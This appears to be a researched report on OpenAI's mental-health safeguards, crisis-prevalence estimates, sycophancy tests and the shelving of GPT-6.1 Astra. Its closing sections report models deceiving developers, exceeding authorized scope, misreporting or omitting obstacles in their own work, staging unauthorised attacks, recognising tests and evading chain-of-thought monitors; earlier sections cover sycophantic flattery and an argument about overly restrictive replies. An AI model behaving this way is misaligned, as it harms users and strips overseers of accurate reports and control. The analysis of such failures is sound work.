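OpenAI defended the August release by noting it had seen no rise in bad replies during trials on live users. It also ran the tests without the filters and other software that surround the model in ChatGPT and might catch some failures.

Failures are probably rare in ordinary use. For the July release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that replies violating its mental-health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies. That is hundreds of times lower than some of the failure rates in its simulated conversations, mainly because most people ask about things other than mental health.

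Because bad replies are so rare, live trials are also a weak safeguard against a decline. If 0.02% of replies are bad, OpenAI would expect 20 bad ones in a trial of 100,000. If a new model produced 30, the 50% increase could easily be chance. OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that its A/B tests gave wide error bars for this reason. Unless the live trial was very large, an unchanged result is therefore weaker evidence than a significant drop in a test that OpenAI designed to detect one. The company did not give the trial's size.

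OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT voice models released in July, reports different results from two tests of GPT-Live-1. On artificial prompts about emotional reliance, the model scored 91%, up from 72% for the previous voice model. On recordings from real users, it scored 82%, down from 88%, though this fall was not statistically significant. OpenAI explained that real conversations are often more ambiguous and have a longer history. The voice software can also interrupt a reply or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. The Raine family had asked the court to require something similar for conversations about suicide methods.

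OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Two cheaper models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. That is modest reassurance for GPT-6 Sol, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below its own predecessor on self-harm. OpenAI kept updating its models in the autumn, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, the latter dated 29 October.

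OpenAI has kept its promise to test for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies, though it never promised to keep the scores from falling. It deserves credit for publishing unfavourable scores.

### Safety summaries

The October 2025 retraining concerned how ChatGPT responds within a single conversation. But a person in crisis may return many times, and a request that looks harmless in a new chat can be alarming in light of an earlier one. In October, Platformer quoted Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might help with this.

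OpenAI announced its solution on 14 May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes called safety summaries. OpenAI keeps each note for a limited, unspecified time. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT considers it and may calm the conversation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Clinicians advised on when to write a note, how much to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and keeps them separate from the general memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers.

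OpenAI tested the summaries on difficult scenarios that spanned several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Related training for single long conversations improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively.

OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the change, but the reported gains limit how high the earlier rates could have been. If safe responses in long conversations about suicide rose by half, the earlier rate was at most two thirds, since the later one cannot exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. Either way, ChatGPT failed in at least a third of these scenarios before the change. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations in October, so these scenarios were either harder or graded more strictly. The October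 figure was therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT handled cases in which the danger emerges slowly.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more to users, because an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous or suicidal over something they never meant. In ordinary chats, OpenAI's testers found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. The company may later try similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

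### Outside tests and criticism

Few outsiders have tested the retrained model, and those who did focused on teenagers. Common Sense Media found problems in long conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of over 95% that OpenAI published four days after the group's assessment, although the group may have done some of its testing before the update. The University of Texas results were more favourable, but they also came from a simulated child's account. Neither group measured how the model responds to adults with delusions, an area where OpenAI reported one of its largest gains.

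Platformer questioned whether the replies OpenAI intended were good enough. In OpenAI's example for emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model encourages them to value human company, then asks what makes talking to it easier or better. Platformer objected that this question invites the user to praise the chatbot and keep chatting. The objection is persuasive, and it shows a limit of the automated scores, because OpenAI presented this reply as an example of good behaviour.

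Platformer also pointed out that people can easily ignore a hotline number. Heidecke said OpenAI was exploring ways for users to reach a helpline or an emergency contact by pressing a button. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. This extends the idea of parental alerts to adults and, like those alerts, works only if someone set it up before the crisis.

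Some harm from chatbots falls outside all three of OpenAI's areas. Platformer described a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real or hypothetical situations with chatbots. Those who received flattering answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also rated those answers more highly and trusted the chatbots more. A flattering answer would not lower any of OpenAI's mental-health scores unless the user also showed signs of delusion, self-harm or unhealthy attachment.

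## October 2025: how many ChatGPT users are in crisis, and how far the estimates can be trusted

In the post of 27 October 2025 that reported its retraining results, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. It gave separate estimates for users and for messages.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages | Messages, at 18 billion a week |
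|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 9 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

OpenAI published only the percentages. Platformer and other outlets calculated the numbers of people by applying the user percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo calculated the numbers of messages from OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion a week.

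The three groups can overlap, because one person can show signs of both suicidal intent and unhealthy attachment. The number of people in at least one group is therefore between 1.2 million, if the overlap is as large as possible, and 2.96 million, if there is none.

### Users, messages and misreadings

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a single message can be enough to place someone in a group, while most of their other messages may be about other things. The average user sends 22 or 23 messages a week, based on a weekly total of 18 billion. Dividing the 1.8 million messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania by the 560,000 people with such signs gives about three messages per person. This figure is rough because OpenAI rounded the message share to 0.01%. The true share could be from 0.005% to 0.015%, or about two to five messages per person. The same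 calculation does not work for suicide because the message estimate includes implicit signs and the user estimate does not.

Mistaking the 0.05% of messages for a share of users would give a figure of 400,000 people, a third of OpenAI's estimate for explicit suicidal planning or intent.

Some outlets mixed up the categories. Arise TV's *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning alone was twice as high. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, that number came from Wired and covered people who might be expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot before family, school or work. Futurism applied the whole number to suicidal thoughts, which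 doubled the estimate for that group. Wired's total was a maximum because it counted anyone in both groups twice.

### False alarms and missed cases

OpenAI uses software to look for signs of distress in the conversations of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Such a detector is judged by its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall, the share of real cases that it flags. A more sensitive detector usually has higher recall but lower precision, because it also flags more harmless conversations, such as a novelist's questions about a character's suicide.

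High precision is hard to achieve when a condition is rare. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 are affected, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are not OpenAI's.

| Per 10,000 users (assumed figures) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly affected | 6.3 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Not affected | 10.0 | 9,983.0 | 9,993 |
| Total | 16.3 | 9,983.7 | 10,000 |

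The detector flags about 16 of every 10,000 people, but only about 6 of those flagged are affected, so its precision is 39%. A company that published the raw count would report a prevalence of 0.16%, more than double the true 0.07%. Among 800 million users, the detector would flag 1.3 million people, while 560,000 would actually be affected.

A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them by multiplying the flagged share by the precision and dividing by the recall. In the example, 0.163% × 0.387 ÷ 0.9 gives the true 0.07%. But if the error rates are wrong, the corrected estimate will be too. If the company believed that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users when the real rate was 0.12%, its corrected estimate would be 0.09%, which would overcount the people affected by nearly 180,000.

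In a footnote, OpenAI compared detecting users in crisis to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepted some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases to be useful. It called the numbers its "current best estimates" and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly.

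OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected the published percentages for detection errors. It gave no precision, recall, sample size or margin of error, and its system card addendum covered only tests of the model's replies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the 0.07% figure is uncorrected, the true number of affected people would be about 250,000 if the detector had 40% precision and 90% recall, but about 1.26 million if it had 90% precision and 40% recall.

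OpenAI also did not explain how it derived its user estimates from flagged messages. If one flagged message is enough to count a person, the chance of wrongly counting someone rises with each message they send. For someone who sends 22 messages in a week, an error rate of one in 10,000 per message means a 0.22% chance of a wrong flag that week, three times the published share of users for psychosis and mania. The user estimates, which the press quoted far more often, may therefore be less reliable than the message estimates.

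Precision is fairly easy to check, because clinicians can read a random sample of flagged conversations and count the real cases. Recall is much harder to check, because the detector in the example misses 0.7 users in 10,000, and reviewers would need to read the chats of about 1.4 million randomly chosen unflagged users to find 100 missed cases. A company can reduce that work by concentrating on conversations that the detector almost flagged, but it will then overlook people whose distress the detector misses entirely. Reviewers at OpenAI also have other work, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

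OpenAI's rival Anthropic has disclosed more about its methods, though for an easier task. Its 2025 study of emotional conversations with its chatbot Claude used a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from two weeks in April. Anthropic refined its definitions until people and the labelling software agreed more than 80% of the time on a public set of chats. That standard may be good enough for common topics such as career advice, but it would be useless for rare crises, because if 0.07% of cases were real crises, software that never flagged anyone would still agree with a perfect reviewer 99.93% of the time.

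### Whether ChatGPT caused the distress

Some coverage treated the estimates as a measure of the harm chatbots had done. *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent* called the post one of OpenAI's most direct statements on "how AI can exacerbate mental health issues". Futurism linked the figures to crises that unfold after a flattering chatbot validates someone's delusions.

The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT harms or helps users' mental health. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT. The count includes people who were ill long before they opened an account, people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline, and any whom it made worse. Platformer put the question more carefully, asking how far conversations with chatbots trigger or aggravate such conditions.

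There is also no known baseline from before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could have checked older conversations later, but it has not published a comparison with them.

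OpenAI could get better evidence from an experiment, using its A/B tests to compare how many people in each group later show signs of crisis. At a weekly rate of 0.15%, and assuming the detector made no mistakes, it would need about a million users per group, a small part of ChatGPT's audience, to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference. The result could still mislead, because people may confide more in a chatbot that responds well, which would raise the count for the better model. Platformer hoped that updated data would show whether OpenAI's changes had reduced the harms, but a fall in the number of users who mention suicide could also mean that people had stopped trusting ChatGPT with the subject.

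### Comparison with the general population

Surveys find far higher rates of distress than OpenAI's 0.15%, but they cover a year, while OpenAI's estimate covers a week. Platformer, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, reported that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

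The 12.6% of young adults in the survey who had such thoughts during the year each had them in at least one week, so the average weekly rate was at least 12.6% divided by 52, or about 0.24%. The real weekly rate is probably well above that, since many people have such thoughts in more than one week.

Even the survey's lower limit exceeds OpenAI's 0.15%, but this does not show that ChatGPT users are at less risk than other people. The survey asked young Americans about their thoughts, whereas OpenAI looked for explicit planning or intent in what users of all ages and countries typed. A respondent who thinks about suicide every day but uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets would count in the survey but not in OpenAI's estimate. A fair comparison would need a survey of ChatGPT users that asked the same questions over the same period.

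### How many people over a year

The weekly estimates also give only a very wide range for the number of people affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people showed explicit signs of suicidal planning every week, and 62.4 million if a different 1.2 million did so each week. Neither extreme is realistic. If each affected person showed signs in four weeks of the year, for example, the total would be 15.6 million.

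These possibilities call for different measures. A small group in lasting crisis might need continuing human care, while a much larger group in brief crises would depend more on how ChatGPT responds the first time. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to report how many of the people flagged in one week are flagged again in later weeks, which it could do without publishing any conversations.

### Reactions to the estimates

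The figures drew attention beyond the technology press. Three days after OpenAI's post, the medical journal BMJ ran a news item, *ChatGPT* (O'Dowd, 2025), with a headline about more than a million users showing signs of "mental health distress and mania" each week. Platformer welcomed OpenAI's release of the figures and hoped for new data within six months or a year. It also pointed to a conflict of interest, since OpenAI wants people to depend on its products for work and entertainment even as it tries to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users. A company in that position might eventually treat attachment as a sign of success rather than a risk.

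Steven Adler had already called for more disclosure from AI companies, while warning that they tend to publish what reflects well on them. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, set Adler's warning beside the subtitle of OpenAI's post, where the company advertised a 65–80% reduction in bad replies. The prevalence estimates do not reflect well on OpenAI, so it did not publish only good news. Adler's warning applies more strongly to what came afterwards, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop doing so.

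### Later disclosures

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the estimates by early December 2026, and no major rival appears to have published comparable ones. OpenAI has continued to publish test scores, but it warned in its GPT-5.1 system card that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Its July 2026 forecast of replies that violate its mental-health policy reflected real use more closely, but it covered the model's mistakes, not the number of people in distress.

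OpenAI can publish regular statistics when it chooses to. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented new data from Signals, a public series that tracks how people with individual accounts use ChatGPT over time. It highlighted trends in how often people use the service, for what tasks and in which regions, but none in their mental health.

In October 2026 OpenAI released its first data on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that they spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but some of these teenagers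 would have stopped anyway, and measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison with teenagers who didn't see one. Neither outlet reported an estimate of how many teenagers were in distress. In August, Common Sense Media had pointed out that another figure was missing, namely how often OpenAI's systems fail to alert parents when they should.

Anthropic published an account of its mental-health safeguards in December 2025. Its software scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with sources of help. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide, which is sensible, but counting how often it appears would overstate the number of people at risk. Anthropic reported how well its models responded but did not report how many users needed help. In simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in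 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's earlier study of emotional conversations is the closest comparison to OpenAI's estimates, but it measured topics and mood rather than the share of users in crisis. It found that Claude resisted users' requests in less than 10% of coaching and counselling chats, usually for safety reasons, and that users' mood tended to become more positive as conversations went on. A better mood at the end of a chat is only weak evidence of how the person felt the next day.

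### Outside access and comparison over time

Anthropic went further in 2026 by letting outside researchers choose the questions. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but never the conversations. They could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, although the company reviewed the output first and withheld some of it, which affected about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study.

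A similar arrangement at OpenAI would let outsiders test its definitions, but it would not remove the measurement problems. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a sign present in 0.07% of them would appear in only about 175, and chance could move that number by 15% either way. Anthropic also warned its partners that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The company recommended giving Claude a "nothing notable" option or using a separate filter to select the relevant conversations first.

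OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its later measurements might not be comparable with that month's, which would make it hard to track the problem over time. One solution is to run each new detector on a stored sample of older conversations as well, so that the same software produces the figures for both dates. OpenAI did something similar for its model tests when it rescored older models alongside GPT-5.1.

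Even if the detector stays the same, changes in who uses ChatGPT can look like changes in mental health. Raicu noted OpenAI's report that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Suppose the weekly rate is 0.10% in one group of countries and 0.20% in another. If the second group's share of users rises from 30% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 0.13% to 0.15% even though neither group's rate has changed. Publishing separate rates by country and age would reveal this.

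The number of people in crisis also depends on how many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put its audience at 1.2 billion in October 2026. If that is a weekly figure and the rate has stayed at 0.15%, 1.8 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 50% more than a year earlier.

Repeated random samples could track such a weekly rate. To learn how many different people are affected in a year, or whether they get better or worse, researchers would have to follow the same users. Anthropic's pilot did not allow this. Each study drew a separate sample, which helps protect users' identities. The company said it would need to reconsider its privacy safeguards before supporting research that follows people over time.

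## August 2025 to late 2026: whether OpenAI kept its launch rules

On 7 August 2025, three months after promising to change how it approved updates, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported two such tests.

OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy in two ways. The first used a fixed set of messages resembling real ones and scored each reply for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. The second measured replies to real users in early A/B tests, where the chat model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

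OpenAI also changed how it trained GPT-5, using sycophancy scores as a reward signal so that flattering replies received less reward. This is the clearest evidence that the company kept its 29 April promise to refine its training techniques.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score as its result. It had made a similar mistake with thumbs-up clicks in April. GPT-5 may also have learned to avoid only obvious flattery, the risk Steven Adler had warned of.

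Outside tests support the direction of the change. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, a test by the developer Sam Paech in which one model plays a suggestible user over a long conversation. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested a different setting by altering competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asking models for a proof. GPT-5 did best of the models tested but still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Praising a bad business plan and proving a false theorem are different failures, so how often a model does one is weak evidence of how often it does the other.

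### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested at once. Some had built their work around the model, while others described losing a friend. Within a day, Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI decided to retire it.

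OpenAI was therefore selling access to a model that had just scored nearly three times as sycophantic as the new default on the company's own test. The people most attached to GPT-4o were probably also among the most willing to pay for it. This did not break the May promises, which covered the approval of launches and included nothing about bringing back an old model, even though commercial pressure was strongest there.

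OpenAI also changed GPT-5's personality, which Altman said he wanted to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". On 15 August the company made the model friendlier by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported that sycophancy had not risen in internal tests. This was an improvement in procedure, because in April OpenAI had tested a personality change without measuring sycophancy. The company did not publish the scores from the new tests.

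GPT-4o lasted another six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that the preferences of users who liked GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. None of these reasons concerned safety, although the Raine family was by then blaming GPT-4o's design for their son's death.

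The figure of 0.1% understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users, the great majority, no longer could. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, though ChatGPT's daily audience was smaller. OpenAI retired a model it knew to be sycophantic, but only after it had replacements that it expected most of the model's remaining users to accept.

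### Pressure to raise use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The goals attached to his message included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

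In its defence, OpenAI said that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. Altman also argued publicly that month that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable for users without such problems. He said OpenAI had since reduced the serious risks and could relax the restrictions for most adults. A target for daily use means that staff who objected to a popular but flattering model would have been arguing against one of the company's stated goals, much as they had been in April, but it does not prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard.

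In December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. According to The Wall Street Journal, his memo called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Those signals included the one-click feedback that had contributed to the April failure and that OpenAI had never promised to stop using.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how the signals are weighted, and OpenAI does not publish the weights. In the earlier invented example of the soggy-cereal café, the flattering answer beat the candid one by 0.02 when predicted clicks had a weight of 0.2. A new sycophancy signal that took 0.03 off the flattering answer's score would put the candid answer ahead by 0.01. But if the company then raised the weight on clicks to 0.3, the flattering answer would score 0.89 even after the penalty, and the candid one 0.84. A sycophancy signal therefore keeps protecting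 users only if the company strengthens it along with the signals that reward popularity.

### The promises on testing and communication

OpenAI kept its promise to improve its automated tests, at least in the areas where it had been criticized most. Its October 2025 addendum introduced baseline tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies, and the company later replaced the fixed dialogues in its tests with simulated users.

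Sycophancy became harder to track. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, has separate headings for mental health, hallucinations, deception in coding, obedience to restrictions and "metagaming" (a model's reasoning about how people test or oversee it). No heading in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations or alignment names sycophancy. OpenAI may measure some flattery under emotional reliance, but a model can flatter a user's business plan without encouraging emotional attachment. Readers need sycophancy scores from the same test for each new model to tell whether the gains of August 2025 lasted.

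The GPT-6 Astra tests are also relevant to the promise to check models better against the Model Spec. Several tested whether the model respected warnings and restrictions and was honest with users. The tests had shifted from tone towards conduct, probably because by 2026 OpenAI was selling models that carried out long tasks on their own.

OpenAI became considerably better at communicating about small updates. In April 2025, it described the flattering update in a vague release note. On 7 October 2026, it accompanied a routine update with a full safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The document has sections on users under 18, mental health, hallucinations and deception. Later that month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra in similar detail. Such documents disclose known limitations better than a sentence in a release note, because they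 report results alongside the behaviour tested. But they are long and technical, and few people who use ChatGPT for personal advice are likely to read them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever ran the opt-in "alpha" phase, which it had promised only "in some cases". Its A/B tests would not count as opt-in, because the company chooses who receives the new version.

OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking is the hardest to judge from the models it released. It released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 despite a lower score on emotional reliance, and GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite a significant rise in bad replies about self-harm. Neither release clearly broke the promise, because OpenAI had promised to weigh such problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch and had set no level of decline that would automatically stop one. But the two releases show that a measured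 decline was not enough by itself to block a launch.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable model. The Wall Street Journal had first reported the decision earlier that day. The model was due in October, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it was to power both ChatGPT and Codex.

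Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its own actions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, described the faults as high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back.

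These faults are more dangerous together, because a user can notice and undo the damage when a model accurately reports exceeding its instructions, but may not know that anything needs undoing if the model misreports what it did. Jain connected part of the problem to persistence, a quality OpenAI had wanted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI had trained for users' approval, which it valued, and the resulting model also flattered users.

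The decision meets the harder test of whether a safety rule lasted, because it went against OpenAI's commercial interests. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The commercial harm was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and stayed on sale, and OpenAI had a successor ready by 17 November. The delay from the planned October launch was about two and a half to seven weeks.

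### Which rule stopped it

In its May 2025 promise, OpenAI named deception as one of the problems that could block a launch, which fits this case well. But Jain spoke only of a "bar", and Jackson did not mention the promise when analyzing the decision, so any link between the promise and the decision is an inference.

A newer set of rules is the more likely cause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, it paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring, and strengthened "alignment training and thresholds". It kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after setting higher security requirements.

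The company had a second reason for caution. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed early evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards while a model is still in development. OpenAI then introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model had to pass tests of its conduct before staff could use it.

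These rules apply earlier in a model's development than the promise of May 2025, which applied to launches. A model that can attack computer systems may do harm inside the company before its release. Jain made the same point when she said development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". It is not clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed before internal use or at a later review.

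Altman explained the August pause by appealing to an older commitment that had no obvious connection to the flattery scandal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted him as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", which is a general principle about dangerous AI.

The Preparedness Framework alone does not explain the decision either. Under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards for highly capable models. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees its decisions. The framework's thresholds concern what a model is able to do, while Jain's explanation was about how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave.

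One part of the May 2025 promise, to stop a launch on "qualitative signals" alone, also remains untested. Beaumont reported that researchers had voiced concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but poor evaluation scores supported their concerns. No case is publicly known in which testers' impressions outweighed favourable scores.

### Other possible explanations

Jackson expected critics to dismiss the decision as publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. He granted that AI executives' exaggerations have helped their companies in the past. But he pointed out that many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building, and that investors had lately reacted badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI was also admitting that its newest model was more deceptive than the last, which is a poor selling point to businesses that would let it work unsupervised.

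A shortage of computing power could also explain the shelving. On 11 September, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A popular new model could have worsened the shortage. But the article appeared more than two weeks before the shelving, so it cannot show what caused it, and a replacement model does not necessarily need more computing power than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that the next versions got better results with less output.

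Political and competitive motives are easier to believe, though they do not rule out a sincere concern for safety. Beaumont noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, while their companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. In August, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging on whether to slow down, while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Caution could help OpenAI both at the meeting and in its share sale.

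The recent misconduct of OpenAI's own agents probably mattered more. Jackson listed repeated incidents in which they had targeted outside organisations, including one where they accessed Australian government medical data. After that, even a company that cared only about its reputation would have been reckless to release a model more inclined to exceed its authority and hide the fact. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a launch after a run of public failures, when poor test results and its own interests both favour stopping. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do in a year with fewer public failures.

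Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it. Its competitors had a strong incentive to use the delay to get ahead. He wanted a public authority to judge whether a model was safe enough, but none had that power. The public had also learned of the decision from a newspaper.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had said it would keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first released model to reach "High" for speeding up AI research. The company applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

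The new models did not clearly behave better than the version already on sale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed reading of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. If GPT-6.1 Astra had performed worse than that, OpenAI had roughly reversed the decline.

That level was a low standard. On the day of the shelving, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, it created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

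Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting of its own actions. The decline in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have considered an omission less serious than a false statement. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or was held to a lower one.

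OpenAI did make this type of deception easier to see. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", apparently about obstacles that a model fails to disclose. The safety document of 7 October has the same heading, but it does not appear among the deception tests in the GPT-6 Astra card of early September. OpenAI therefore seems to have started publishing results for this test around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

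Other results make the good scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned, concluded that merely similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground. That does not strictly follow, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but test awareness does weaken the case for treating equal scores as evidence of equal safety.

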